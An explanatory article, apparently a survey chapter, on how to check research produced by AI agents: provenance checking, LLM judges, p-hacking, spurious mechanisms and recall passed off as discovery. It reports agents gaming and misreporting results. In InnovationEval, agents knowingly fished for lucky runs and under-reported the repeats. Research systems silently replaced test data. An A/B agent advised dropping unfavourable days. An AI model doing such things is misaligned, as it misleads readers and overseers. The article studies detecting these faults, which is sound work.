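The scores in the table assume that the passage around 2.37% has twelve relevant words, including "weather", "winter" and "error" but not "baseline" or "summer". The baseline's summer entry contains one of these words. Together, the two contexts contain 14 distinct words, so the score is 1 ÷ (√14 × √12), or 0.08. The checker requires at least 0.12, so it does not certify the claim. If the paper had reported the correct 2.58%, the score would have been 0.25.

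The checker then runs a second test to guard against chance matches. It creates up to ten decoys by moving the number up and down in small steps, and looks for each decoy in the same files. For 2.58, the decoys run from 2.48 to 2.68. The checker certifies the number only if it scores higher than every decoy. In the forecasting file, no decoy matches anything, so 2.58 passes. But if the agent had saved hundreds of winter errors for the weather model, most decoys would match an entry with an equally good label, and finding 2.58 there would be weak evidence that the experiment produced it.

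In one of the real papers, the checker certified an entropy of 0.8749 bits because it matched a value of 0.87487 whose label contained the words "entropy" and "bits", and no decoy scored as high. In another, the checker did not certify a reported result of 0.1000 because it matched 24 entries, and the best match was a training setting with a score of 0.11.

The two tests catch different errors. Among the hand-labelled numbers, only the context score helped exclude misattributed ones, and adding the decoys did not make the certified numbers more reliable. The decoys helped with numbers that had been slightly altered and were therefore certain to be wrong. The checker would have certified 19% of these on context alone, but it certified only 1.3% with the decoys.

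The checker can still make mistakes. If the forecasting paper had reported the baseline's winter error, 2.71%, as the weather model's, the entry would have scored 0.16 and no decoy would have matched, so the checker would have certified a misattributed number. It also skips whole numbers, most of which are counts or years, so it would not catch a claim of 400 training rounds when the log shows 320. Like a re-run, it cannot show whether the experiment was sound.

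### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled numbers, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed its rules before labelling any numbers, so they could not have tuned it to the labels. In the held-out sample, 27 of the 29 numbers it certified were traceable.

However, it certifies only an estimated 23% of the numerical claims in a paper, and an estimated 57% of the uncertified claims in the test sample were traceable. For every 100 claims, a reader who rejected all the uncertified ones would therefore discard about 44 traceable claims along with 33 unsupported ones. The checker often misses a traceable claim because the sentence contains several numbers, which weakens the match, or because a vaguely labelled log line scores higher than the right entry.

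A language model misses far fewer traceable numbers than the checker but accepts more misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same passages and best-matching entries that the human annotators saw. It recognized 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones, whereas the checker accepted only seven unsupported numbers of any kind. On the 129 numbers that were not used to tune any of the methods, the two agreed on 52, of which 51 were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the model to choose which of the remaining numbers people should check first.

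Alfaqeeh and colleagues also recommend that agents insert numbers directly from labelled results files instead of retyping them. This would prevent copying errors and make numbers easier to trace, but an agent that chose the wrong entry would still insert the wrong number.

Comparing agents by the share of their numbers that the checker certifies is risky. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute this gap to how traceable the numbers are, not to how readable the files are, because the checker recognized about half of the labelled traceable numbers both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents combined. But if the checker had recognized only half of GPT-6 Astra's traceable numbers, it could not have certified 76% of all the numbers in that agent's papers. Clearer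 file labels probably explain part of the gap. The GPT-6 Astra figure also comes from only four papers, because many submissions had files too large to process.

### How much depends on the judge

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-performing agent, so it may have favoured its own work. Lee and colleagues tested the judge by asking scientists to assess three AI-written follow-ups to their own papers. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether the follow-ups had met their goals. But Lee and colleagues did not ask the scientists about integrity, and they checked the judge only against faults the scientists had raised, which doesn't measure how often it finds faults that aren't there.

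Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers using the same questions. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Claude passed seven papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed. Nobody has checked which judge's answers are closer to a human expert's on the disputed questions.

Both judges found the fewest faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents, so any bias GPT-6 Astra has towards its own company's models is unlikely to explain their lead. Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra towards every group. The gap in percentage points was largest for Anthropic's agents, which failed 8.1% of the integrity questions under Claude Opus 5.5 and 16.7% under GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents failed 1.3% and 3.5%, which is a larger gap in proportion. With only 30 papers, the differences between groups could be due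 to chance. The two judges also ran in different software, which could account for some of their disagreement.

Even the finding that no paper met all three conditions depends slightly on the judge. Lee and colleagues had both models grade the same 52 papers four times. Claude Opus 5.5 was inconsistent about whether one paper met all the conditions, so it must have passed that paper at least once.

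## Testing whether the results support the conclusion

A paper can report real, traceable numbers and still reach a false conclusion. Suppose the forecasting agent tests its weather model on 12 regional grids, finds a clear gain on two of them, and writes a paper about only those two. A re-run and a provenance check would confirm both results, but the reader also needs the results from the other ten grids to judge whether the conclusion holds.

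*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studies four faults that can make a weak method look strong in automated machine-learning research. Each has a typical sign and a test that can expose it.

| Fault | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks an easy benchmark | The paper leaves out harder or more common benchmarks without giving a reason | Run the method on benchmarks that someone else picks |
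| Test data leak into training | The score is higher than the data should allow | Look for overlap between training and test data in the code, then score the model on new data |
| The agent changes the metric after seeing the results | The paper's metric is not the one in the task or plan | Compute the original metric from the saved predictions |
| The agent reports only the best of many runs | The log contains more runs than the paper | Run the chosen method with fresh seeds and report the average |

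### Traps for two research systems

Luo and colleagues tested AI-Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, another open-source paper-writing system, on a task they invented, because the models inside these systems might have seen any existing benchmark during training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule labels it "accept" or "reject". The rule might require, for example, exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The research system has to develop a program that learns to predict the labels.

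In a test of benchmark choice, each system had to pick four of 20 versions of the task, which were listed under random five-letter names. The only clue to difficulty was an invented "best previous score" for each version. With these scores, AI-Scientist-v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% without them. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy versions, but it still chose poorly, taking the first four on the list, whatever their order, in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

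To detect leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the test items, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would still score only 80% or 70%. A clearly higher score would suggest that the program had access to the test labels. Six of 40 runs exceeded this limit, three of them with a score of 100%, but neither system had trained on the test data. Instead, the systems had replaced the test set with a small sample of it or with data they had generated themselves, and some of their papers did not mention this.

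To test how the systems chose metrics, Luo and colleagues let them report two equally sensible versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to items with many different shapes and the other to items with many different colours. They planted errors in the test labels that lowered one score more than the other. They found no evidence that the systems deliberately picked the higher score. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-weighted score in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, including the ten where it was the lower one. AI-Scientist-v2 reported neither score in 16 of 40 runs and used other measures instead. A reader who saw only a system's paper could not tell such arbitrary choices from dishonest ones.

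The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which experiment to continue with or report. Developers normally compare versions of a program on validation data, a separate held-back set, and use the test set once at the end. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst, and reversed their test scores so that the worst experiment had the best score. They left the training and validation scores unchanged, so a system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before. AI-Scientist-v2 never chose the worst experiment in 200 trials before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

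Once test scores influence which experiment is chosen, the winner's test score is partly luck and no longer measures how well the method does on unseen data, although a careful researcher might also distrust an experiment with a high validation score and a low test score. Both systems date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents, though the same traps would work on newer ones.

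### What a detector gains from logs and code

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the four faults in finished projects. They assembled 200 projects for each fault, half of which had the fault. The model judged each project both from the paper alone and from the paper with the logs and code. Each cell below gives the figure for the paper alone, followed by the figure for the paper with the logs and code.

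| Fault | Correct verdicts | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Best of many runs | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47.0% → 78.3% | 44.3% → 30.0% |

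Verdicts based on the paper alone were little better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. The full record helped with every fault. It also raised the F1 score from 0.48 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of faulty projects caught with the share of flags that are right.

The detector is still too weak to settle whether a project is faulty, but its flags can help people decide what to read first. With the full record, a flag multiplies the odds that a project is faulty by 78.3 ÷ 30, or about 2.6. If one project in ten were faulty, only about 22% of the flagged projects would be faulty.

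The comparison may also exaggerate the value of logs and code. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues planted them by hand. For leakage, they describe editing the code and the logs but don't mention editing the paper. If the paper stayed the same, it contained no trace of the fault for the model to find.

### How chance rewards many attempts

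A statistical test at the 5% level gives a false positive, an apparent effect where none exists, one time in twenty. If an agent runs 20 independent tests and there is nothing to find, the chance that every test correctly comes out negative is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Therefore:

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The usual correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests must then pass at the 0.25% level, which lowers the overall chance of a false positive to just under 5%. Tests on the same data are usually correlated, so the uncorrected risk is often lower than 64%, but it is still above 5%. The correction works only if the checker knows how many tests the agent ran, and the paper may mention just one.

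Repeated training runs cause the same problem. If the runs are equally good and their scores vary normally, a standard formula, which Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use in *The Implementation Lottery*, gives the best score to expect:

expected best score = average score + c × standard deviation

Here c depends only on the number of runs, and for ten runs it is about 1.54. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of ten seeds will look about 0.8 points better than the average, even though nothing has improved. The gap is already about 0.6 points with five seeds and only about 1.25 with a hundred, so an agent does not need many attempts to produce a gain large enough to publish.

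A checker can expose this by running the chosen method and the baseline with ten new seeds each and comparing the averages. The difference between two such averages typically varies by only about 0.2 points, so a real gain of 0.8 points would stand out, while one due to luck would mostly disappear.

Rerunning a program with new seeds tests that program, but papers usually claim that an idea works. Ning and colleagues measured the difference on 18 classification tasks. For each task, agents wrote five programs for each of four ideas. The researchers chose the idea with the best average score and kept its best program. On separate data, they then compared it with 12 new programs written from the same description. The kept program beat the baseline by 0.48 points when agents worked under tight limits and by 0.80 when they had more freedom. The new programs gained only 0.10 and 0.35 points.

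Most of the kept program's gain is therefore probably real, but a new program written from the paper's description will probably gain less. These averages depend heavily on a few tasks. On the median task, the kept program was only 0.02 to 0.03 points better than the new programs.

### Choosing among defensible analyses

P-hacking means trying one reasonable analysis after another until a result is statistically significant, then reporting only that one. This used to take a researcher days. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) estimate that an agent needs about 15 minutes and $1.68 to try 100 analyses and report one.

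Miao and colleagues gave agents four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Agents working on the same question had the same data and the same instruction to be rigorous, but each was also given a short paragraph describing a belief, with half assigned to each side of the dispute. Agents given pro-immigration beliefs tended to find that immigration raises support for welfare, and agents given the opposite beliefs tended to find that it lowers it. The two groups' findings still differed, but by less, after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare.

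The two groups started with nearly identical results, but their results diverged over ten rounds of analysis. One agent took a negative result as evidence for its belief. Another got almost the same result, blamed it on differences between countries, and added controls. Both responses are defensible, so reviewers had little to object to. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and most of the human experts on each panel agreed for 31 of the 40 reports they checked. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99 analyses.

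Miao and colleagues propose a measure called the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run and record many analyses. They applied it to an earlier study in which human teams had analysed the immigration data, and found that 13.5% of the teams' results fell in the most extreme 5% of analyses. Without selection, about 5% should have. The measure assumes that the agents try roughly the analyses that experts would consider reasonable. An unusual analysis can also be the best one, so a low m-value is a reason to ask how the analyst chose it.

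Agents may also suggest questionable choices themselves. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users. In some sessions, it recommended removing data from days with unfavourable results. One user had asked whether there were valid reasons to remove a date, and such wording can lead an agent to p-hack when it would otherwise refuse. A checker can put the missing days back and see whether the effect remains.

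Other choices are harder to notice. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists switching to another model version after seeing early results, and giving some conditions more time or computing than others. Registering the plan in advance is a weaker defence here. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can run and revise an analysis with an available model straight away, so a researcher could do this before registering anything. The paper proposes registering the analysis for a model that does not exist yet.

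### InnovationEval and the best of many runs

InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, produced a clear case of best-of-many reporting. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen it, and neither had internet access.

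When their ideas did not work, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation between them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues add that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately, which gave them several chances to benefit from luck. The transcripts show that both agents recognized that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model during training). Its paper mentioned the repeats only briefly and for some of the metrics, and Sol's paper did not mention them.

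Little of the improvement remained after Owen and Bye corrected for this. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. It achieved 15% when they counted only the part of the method that met the task's rules and compared scores after similar training times. Even that part seemed to be copied from earlier methods.

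Owen and Bye do not know whether the agents meant to cheat or were confused. A checker does not need to know, since the correction is the same either way. InnovationEval does not show how often agents behave like this elsewhere, because it used only one research problem and the agents were under pressure to beat a strong baseline.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes another recent trial, covering two projects in which reviewers read all the code that the agents committed and their raw exchanges with the model. The reviewers found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Some of the reviewers' collaborators thought the agents had settled on a negative result too early. This can also mislead readers if the agents claim that there is no effect when they only failed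 to find one.

### Rules that fail outside the tested range

A result that holds up on new data can still come with a false explanation. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave agents a simulated light detector buried in ice. Electrons and muons produce flashes of light as they pass the detector, and the agents had to find out whether they could tell the two particles apart by the photons' arrival times.

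Three of the five agents with open-ended instructions measured the share of photons that arrived in the first 20 to 25% of each flash. At a distance of 10 metres, this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper burst at the start. But when Eulig counted the photons in the first nanosecond of the same flashes, muons had the sharper start, with 37% of their photons arriving in that time compared with 17% for electrons.

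The agents' measure had picked up brightness. At 10 metres, an electron produced about eight times as many photons as a muon, and a few late ones made the flash last longer, so most of the light fell within its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles gave only about four photons, the share of light in the first quarter was 51% for each in the agents' own data. More test data from 10 metres would have confirmed the measure every time.

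Eulig proposes a check under shifted conditions:

1. Find the agent's explanation of why its method works.
2. Derive from it which of two values should be larger under a condition that the agent did not use to support the explanation.
3. Find or collect data for that condition.
4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the explanation before anyone relies on it.

For example, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash argued that photons from electrons always arrive over a wider spread of times than those from muons. The claim could be checked without a new simulation, because the agent's own results showed a wider spread for muons at 20 and 25 metres.

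Eulig found a correct result with a wrong explanation in four of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and three of eight with Gemini models. The shifted-conditions check flagged four of these seven. To flag the other three, Eulig had to recompute the results with the first-nanosecond measure, which requires already knowing a sound measure. Eulig classified the runs alone and designed both checks afterward, so catching all seven does not predict how many errors the checks would catch elsewhere. Passing both checks does not prove an explanation right, since a wrong one can make correct predictions under every condition tested.

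Agents that were careful at one step were not always careful at the next. In one group, all five agents rejected a false statement about electrons in their instructions because their data contradicted it. One of the five then defended its choice of measure by claiming that muon photons arrive over a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, though its own results at 10 metres showed a spread of 6.7 nanoseconds. Requiring agents to challenge their conclusions did not reliably help either. None of the five Claude agents with this requirement gave a wrong explanation, but both Gemini agents did.

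The forecasting paper would probably fail the check too. If weather matters because people heat and cool their homes, the gain should be much smaller in mild months such as April. We would have no particular reason to expect that if the gain came from two extra years of training data.

Eulig concedes that accuracy on held-back data is enough for many practical uses, provided the model is used under the same conditions as in the test. The electricity company can use a forecasting model without knowing why it works, as long as next winter's demand follows past patterns. If thousands of homes switch from gas heating to electric heat pumps, the model's past accuracy no longer reliably predicts its future accuracy, and a wrong explanation of why it works could lead the company to trust it when it should not.

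## Telling a discovery from something the model already knew

Electricity companies have known for decades that demand depends on the weather. If the forecasting agent had compared its two models fairly and found a real gain, its conclusion would have been true and well supported, but hardly a discovery. Language models are trained on much of the scientific literature, so a finding that an agent attributes to the data it analyzed may come from the model's training instead.

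### Three things that can pass for a discovery

An agent may repeat a published result, which can be valuable as a replication if the new paper makes this clear. But if the agent or its user presents the result as new, the original researchers lose credit, and readers may mistake one finding for two independent ones.

An agent may also combine published results that nobody had put together before. Human scientists often make discoveries this way, so a result can be new even if everything it draws on was already published. But how much the agent had to add still matters, because companies use such results as evidence of what their systems can do.

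Recall is harder to spot because the agent still loads the files and runs sensible code, then gives the answer it would have given without the data. If the remembered answer is right, nobody notices. Recall does harm when the data disagree with the literature, as happens at the start of many discoveries, and the agent reports the familiar answer.

Recall can still be useful. Someone who needs the melting point of a metal doesn't care whether the model remembered it or worked it out. But recall adds no evidence, so if ten agents "confirm" a published finding from memory, the case for it is no stronger than before.

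### Asking the question without the data

The simplest test is to ask the model the same question several times without the data. If it gives the same answer as it did with the data, it may have learned that answer in training.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics*, made this comparison with an agent that studies language. They connected a model to a searchable collection of 69 English texts, roughly 5 million words, and told it only to investigate intensifiers, words such as "very" and "really". The agent began with four hypotheses based on what the model already knew. It added a fifth, about differences between kinds of writing, after noticing an unexpected pattern in the texts. Its findings included a shift from "so" to "very" and later to "really".

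Without the texts, the same model could only vaguely describe the direction of such changes. The texts supplied precise figures and could have contradicted the model's expectations. This suggests that the model was at least partly recalling the general trend but took the measurements from the texts.

The agent also repeated two published studies on a larger collection and got closely matching results. The model may have read both studies, so agreement alone proves little. The log of its queries is better evidence, because anyone can rerun them on the collection and check whether they return the same counts.

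Testing whether a model can answer without the data doesn't prove how it reached its answer when it had them. It may have analysed the data even though it could have answered without them. If it fails without the data, it may still have relied on memory when it had them, because a file name or a column heading can prompt recall of a study in its training data.

### Changing the data so that the answer changes

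Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, test for recall by altering the data. They call an answer evidence-grounded if it follows what the supplied data support. To find out, they run the same agent on the original data and on three edited versions:

- In one version the evidence is intact and only details such as the order of the cells differ, so the answer should stay the same.
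- Another version lacks the decisive evidence, so the agent should change its answer or state that the data cannot decide.
- In the last version the evidence points to a different answer, and the agent should switch to it.

Before running the agents, Zhang and Li choose a statistic that determines which answer the data support. They recompute it on every version to confirm that the edit worked.

One of their questions is which of four genes was used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in human hamstring tendon. The statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. In the original data, it is highest for PECAM1, a well-known marker of endothelial cells. Six agents together answered the question 16 times on each version of the data.

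| Version of the data | Answer the data support | Answers in 16 runs | Runs the benchmark marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | PECAM1 | PECAM1 in all 16 | 16 |
| Cells and genes reordered | PECAM1 | PECAM1 in all 16 | 16 |
| PECAM1 deleted | None | PECAM1 in all 16, but three stated that the data could not decide | 16 |
| Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | PAX7 | PAX7 in 5, PECAM1 in 11 | 11 |

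In one run without PECAM1, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". The benchmark gave that run full marks and penalized the five runs that followed the swapped data.

Zhang and Li combine the tests into one measure:

evidence-grounded accuracy = share of runs that are correct on the original data, react when the evidence is removed, and switch when it is reversed

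For this question, ordinary accuracy is 100%, but evidence-grounded accuracy is 19% (3 of 16 runs). Claude Haiku 4.5 produced all three.

Reading a single run more closely would not reveal the difference. Two agents could run identical code on the original data and give identical answers, even if only one would change its answer when the data changed.

The full test had 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. Three Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without it, and their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. After Zhang and Li removed the decisive evidence, the models said in only 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in most of those runs they still picked the original answer. They followed reversed evidence 61% of the time.

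To see whether the models lacked skill or relied too much on memory, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions:

| Claude models, ten gene questions | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Accuracy with the original data barely changed, so the models could do the analysis, but their knowledge of the named genes had probably been overriding it. Hiding names is therefore an easy precaution for other studies too, though the models still recognized the study behind one of the ten questions.

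Keeping the original answer can be reasonable. A biologist who saw PAX7 behaving exactly like PECAM1 might suspect that someone had mixed up the labels. The tendon question is also about which marker "was used", and altering the data doesn't change what the original researchers did. But most runs that kept the original answer after a reversal mentioned no conflict. The success rate was only slightly higher, at 67%, for reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types.

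The multiple-choice format also led agents to guess. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the credit agents received for answers without evidence fell by more than half.

LLM judges had the same weakness as the benchmark. A judge running on Claude Opus 5.5 compared each run with the original answer, so it scored a run that followed reversed evidence above one that ignored it only about 12% of the time. The figure rose to 83% when the judge's instructions added that matching the original answer was not enough. A research loop that learned from scores given without that instruction would teach its agent to ignore surprising data.

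The test takes a lot of work because someone has to know which edit will change the right answer and make that edit by hand. Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions could be decided by a single statistic, and the original data did not support the official answer for four of those. Edits can also leave traces. In an early trial, one agent used a file name stored inside a compressed file to work out that two genes had been swapped.

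A checker can use the same idea where no answer key exists. In the forecasting example, the checker could randomly shuffle the weather data across days and have the agent repeat the study. A gain that came from weather would disappear, but this one would stay close to 5% because the extra years of training data are still there. If the agent again concluded that weather matters, it would be repeating what it already knew. Passing such a test shows only that the answer depends on the data. The analysis could still be careless, or someone else could have published the result years ago.

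### Using publication dates

A checker can judge novelty by picking a date and counting a claim as new only if nobody had published it by then. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built this rule into *TruthInsightBench*, a set of 40 tasks based on studies published between 2018 and 2024. The agent receives a study's data and a neutral goal, but not the study's conclusions, and decides what to claim. Each task has a cut-off date before the study's publication, and an LLM judge compares the agent's claims only with literature from before that date. An agent that reaches the study's own finding can therefore get credit for novelty.

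Novelty is worth 10 of the 100 points for each claim. Four agents, all running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, earned 83% to 87% of the novelty points, but only 11% to 16% of the points for testing claims against controls and rival explanations. They scored between 58 and 60 overall.

The high novelty scores are weak evidence that the agents mostly formed their claims from the data, which is how Yang and colleagues interpret them. The model dates from 2026, so its training data may well have included many of the 40 studies. A finding recalled from one of them would still count as new, because the rule only tests whether a claim was new at the cut-off. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such recall. Showing that the agent discovered a claim requires a model trained on nothing later than the cut-off.

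Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained two open models to propose chemical formulas that fit a given set of elements, properties and structure. The models had knowledge cutoffs of June and August 2024, and were tested on formulas that first appeared in the Materials Project database after November 2024, so they could not have memorized these formulas from the database.

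The agent might still have seen some of them elsewhere, because the database is an imperfect record of what chemists know, as Di Gianluca and colleagues found. Web access would also invalidate this kind of test, since the agent could look up anything published after its training.

### Which training data lead to discoveries

Uzunoglu and colleagues ran these experiments to test a theory, published in November 2026, of how a model's discoveries depend on its training data. The theory builds on a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 ÷ 100, or 20%. For training data, the corresponding figure is:

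monofact rate = number of facts that appear exactly once ÷ number of training examples

A high rate suggests that many true facts are missing from the training data. A well-calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often statements really occur, will then produce many statements it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala had used this reasoning in 2024 to explain why such models must sometimes state falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues add that some unseen statements are more plausible than others, and that discoveries come from this plausible group. Leaving out corrections for poor calibration and small samples, they show that:

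α × (1 − w) × monofact rate ≤ expected share of discoveries ≤ β × monofact rate

Each plausible candidate has a probability between α and β of being true, and w is the share of the model's unseen statements that are not plausible. The theory also implies that a model will make one false claim for every discovery if half of the plausible candidates it proposes are true.

The experiments varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, from 0 to 100%. As this share rose, the models got more test formulas exactly right. The same pattern appeared in a second task, predicting changes to DNA. It also held when the number of different combinations stayed fixed, so variety alone does not explain it. It disappeared when the models trained several times on the same examples, which made their calibration worse.

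In a second stage of training, the models learned from reasoning written by Claude Opus 5, a newer model that may have known some of the answers. This probably doesn't explain the pattern, because the pattern was already present after the first stage.

When the test formulas came from the same period as the training data, discoveries and false proposals both increased. A model that is good at proposing new truths may therefore need more checking. The theory does not provide a way to identify which proposals are discoveries, and its bounds are hard to calculate in practice because α and β are hard to estimate.

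### Searching the literature

Finding a result in print proves that it is old, but failing to find it is much weaker evidence that it is new, because the earlier work may use different terms or be in another language. It makes sense to use both experts, who sometimes know of unpublished work, and machines, which can read far more papers in far more fields.

A search by the model that produced a result is not enough to show that the result is new. Mossel (2026) points out in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that the model often reports only that it could not find the result elsewhere, and the user then declares it new.

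A successful machine search can also lead to a false claim. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which ones are open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted the post.

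The solutions were in the papers, so nobody had to investigate the model's memory to settle this. The searches were useful because mathematicians learned from them which problems they could stop working on. A few days earlier, Weil's colleague Sébastien Bubeck had described a similar find more accurately, as a literature search that turned up a solution about 20 years old.

### Google's co-scientist and the phage tails

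José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London study phage-inducible chromosomal islands. These are stretches of bacterial DNA that spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. One family of islands makes its own protein shells but needs a phage's tail to enter a new cell. A tail can usually attach only to certain bacteria, yet the same islands are found in very different species. After years of work, the team found that the islands can use tails from many different phages.

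Before publishing this, Penadés's team put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system of language-model agents that proposes hypotheses. Two days later it returned five ranked hypotheses, and the top one was the team's own answer. Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

*New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the system had been working with a paper the team published in 2023. That paper had shown that the islands steal phage tails, although the team then thought the islands could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. Penadés told the magazine that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put the pieces together.

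This makes the hypothesis a recombination. The team's experiments had already shown that it was true, and the system could not have copied the final answer because it had not been published. But the 2023 paper had made the remaining step much shorter than the first reports suggested. The system may still have done something the experts had found hard, because it did not start from their assumption about where the tails came from. Repeating the question without the paper would be only a partial check, since the paper might also be in the underlying model's training data.

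### Anthropic's viral DNA pattern

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (September 23, 2026) presented the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), about 950 Claude agents searched more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours. As MIT Technology Review explains in *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), they found a pattern of repeats around a known enzyme, not a new sequence. Anthropic compared the enzyme system to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a widely used method of gene editing.

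Anthropic's scientists then tested the system in the laboratory, but its function is still unknown. The comparison with CRISPR is therefore based on how the system looks, and nobody has shown that it works in a similar way. One biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

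Anthropic argued that the finding was new because nobody had catalogued this particular pattern. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had found it first. Perfil dates the earlier research to 2022, and Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) traces it to unpublished doctoral work, which a search of catalogues and journals could easily have missed.

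Mestre also used Claude regularly in his work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with the model. He wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations. Anthropic denies this, and Mestre has stopped using Claude.

The agents could also have found the pattern independently, since it was in the sequences they searched. An altered-data test, such as scrambling the DNA around the enzyme to destroy the repeats, could help show whether they did. If the agents still reported the repeats, memory would be the likely source. If they didn't, the finding depended on the sequences, but the agents could still have remembered where to look.

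### Can outsiders settle these claims?

Mossel argues that outsiders currently cannot tell whether a model reasoned its way to a result or reproduced someone else's work without credit. He relies on the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. To refute the claim that a model discovered something, a critic would have to find the result in the training data, which companies keep private. Critics often cannot repeat the experiment either, because companies keep updating their models. Mossel therefore proposes that anyone who credits an AI system with a discovery should publish four things:

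| Disclosure | What it would let others check |
|---|---|
| Training code | How the developers produced the model |
| Training data, in searchable form | Whether the result or a close variant was already there |
| Model design and weights | Whether the same model gives the result again |
| Full transcripts | How much of the idea came from people |

He considers the training data the most important and the transcripts the easiest to provide. No major commercial model comes with its training data, though IBM has released the data, training procedure and weights for its Granite models.

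Requiring all four disclosures would leave almost every current claim unsettled, including some already backed by strong evidence. If a problem was still open when a model's training ended, the model cannot have memorized a published solution. This argument is very strong for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years and a published one would have been famous. That history, rather than the Lean check, is the evidence that the proof was new.

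The argument is weaker for obscure problems, where "open" may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough for an existing solution, as with the Erdős problems. It also doesn't cover unpublished work that a model might have seen in private conversations.

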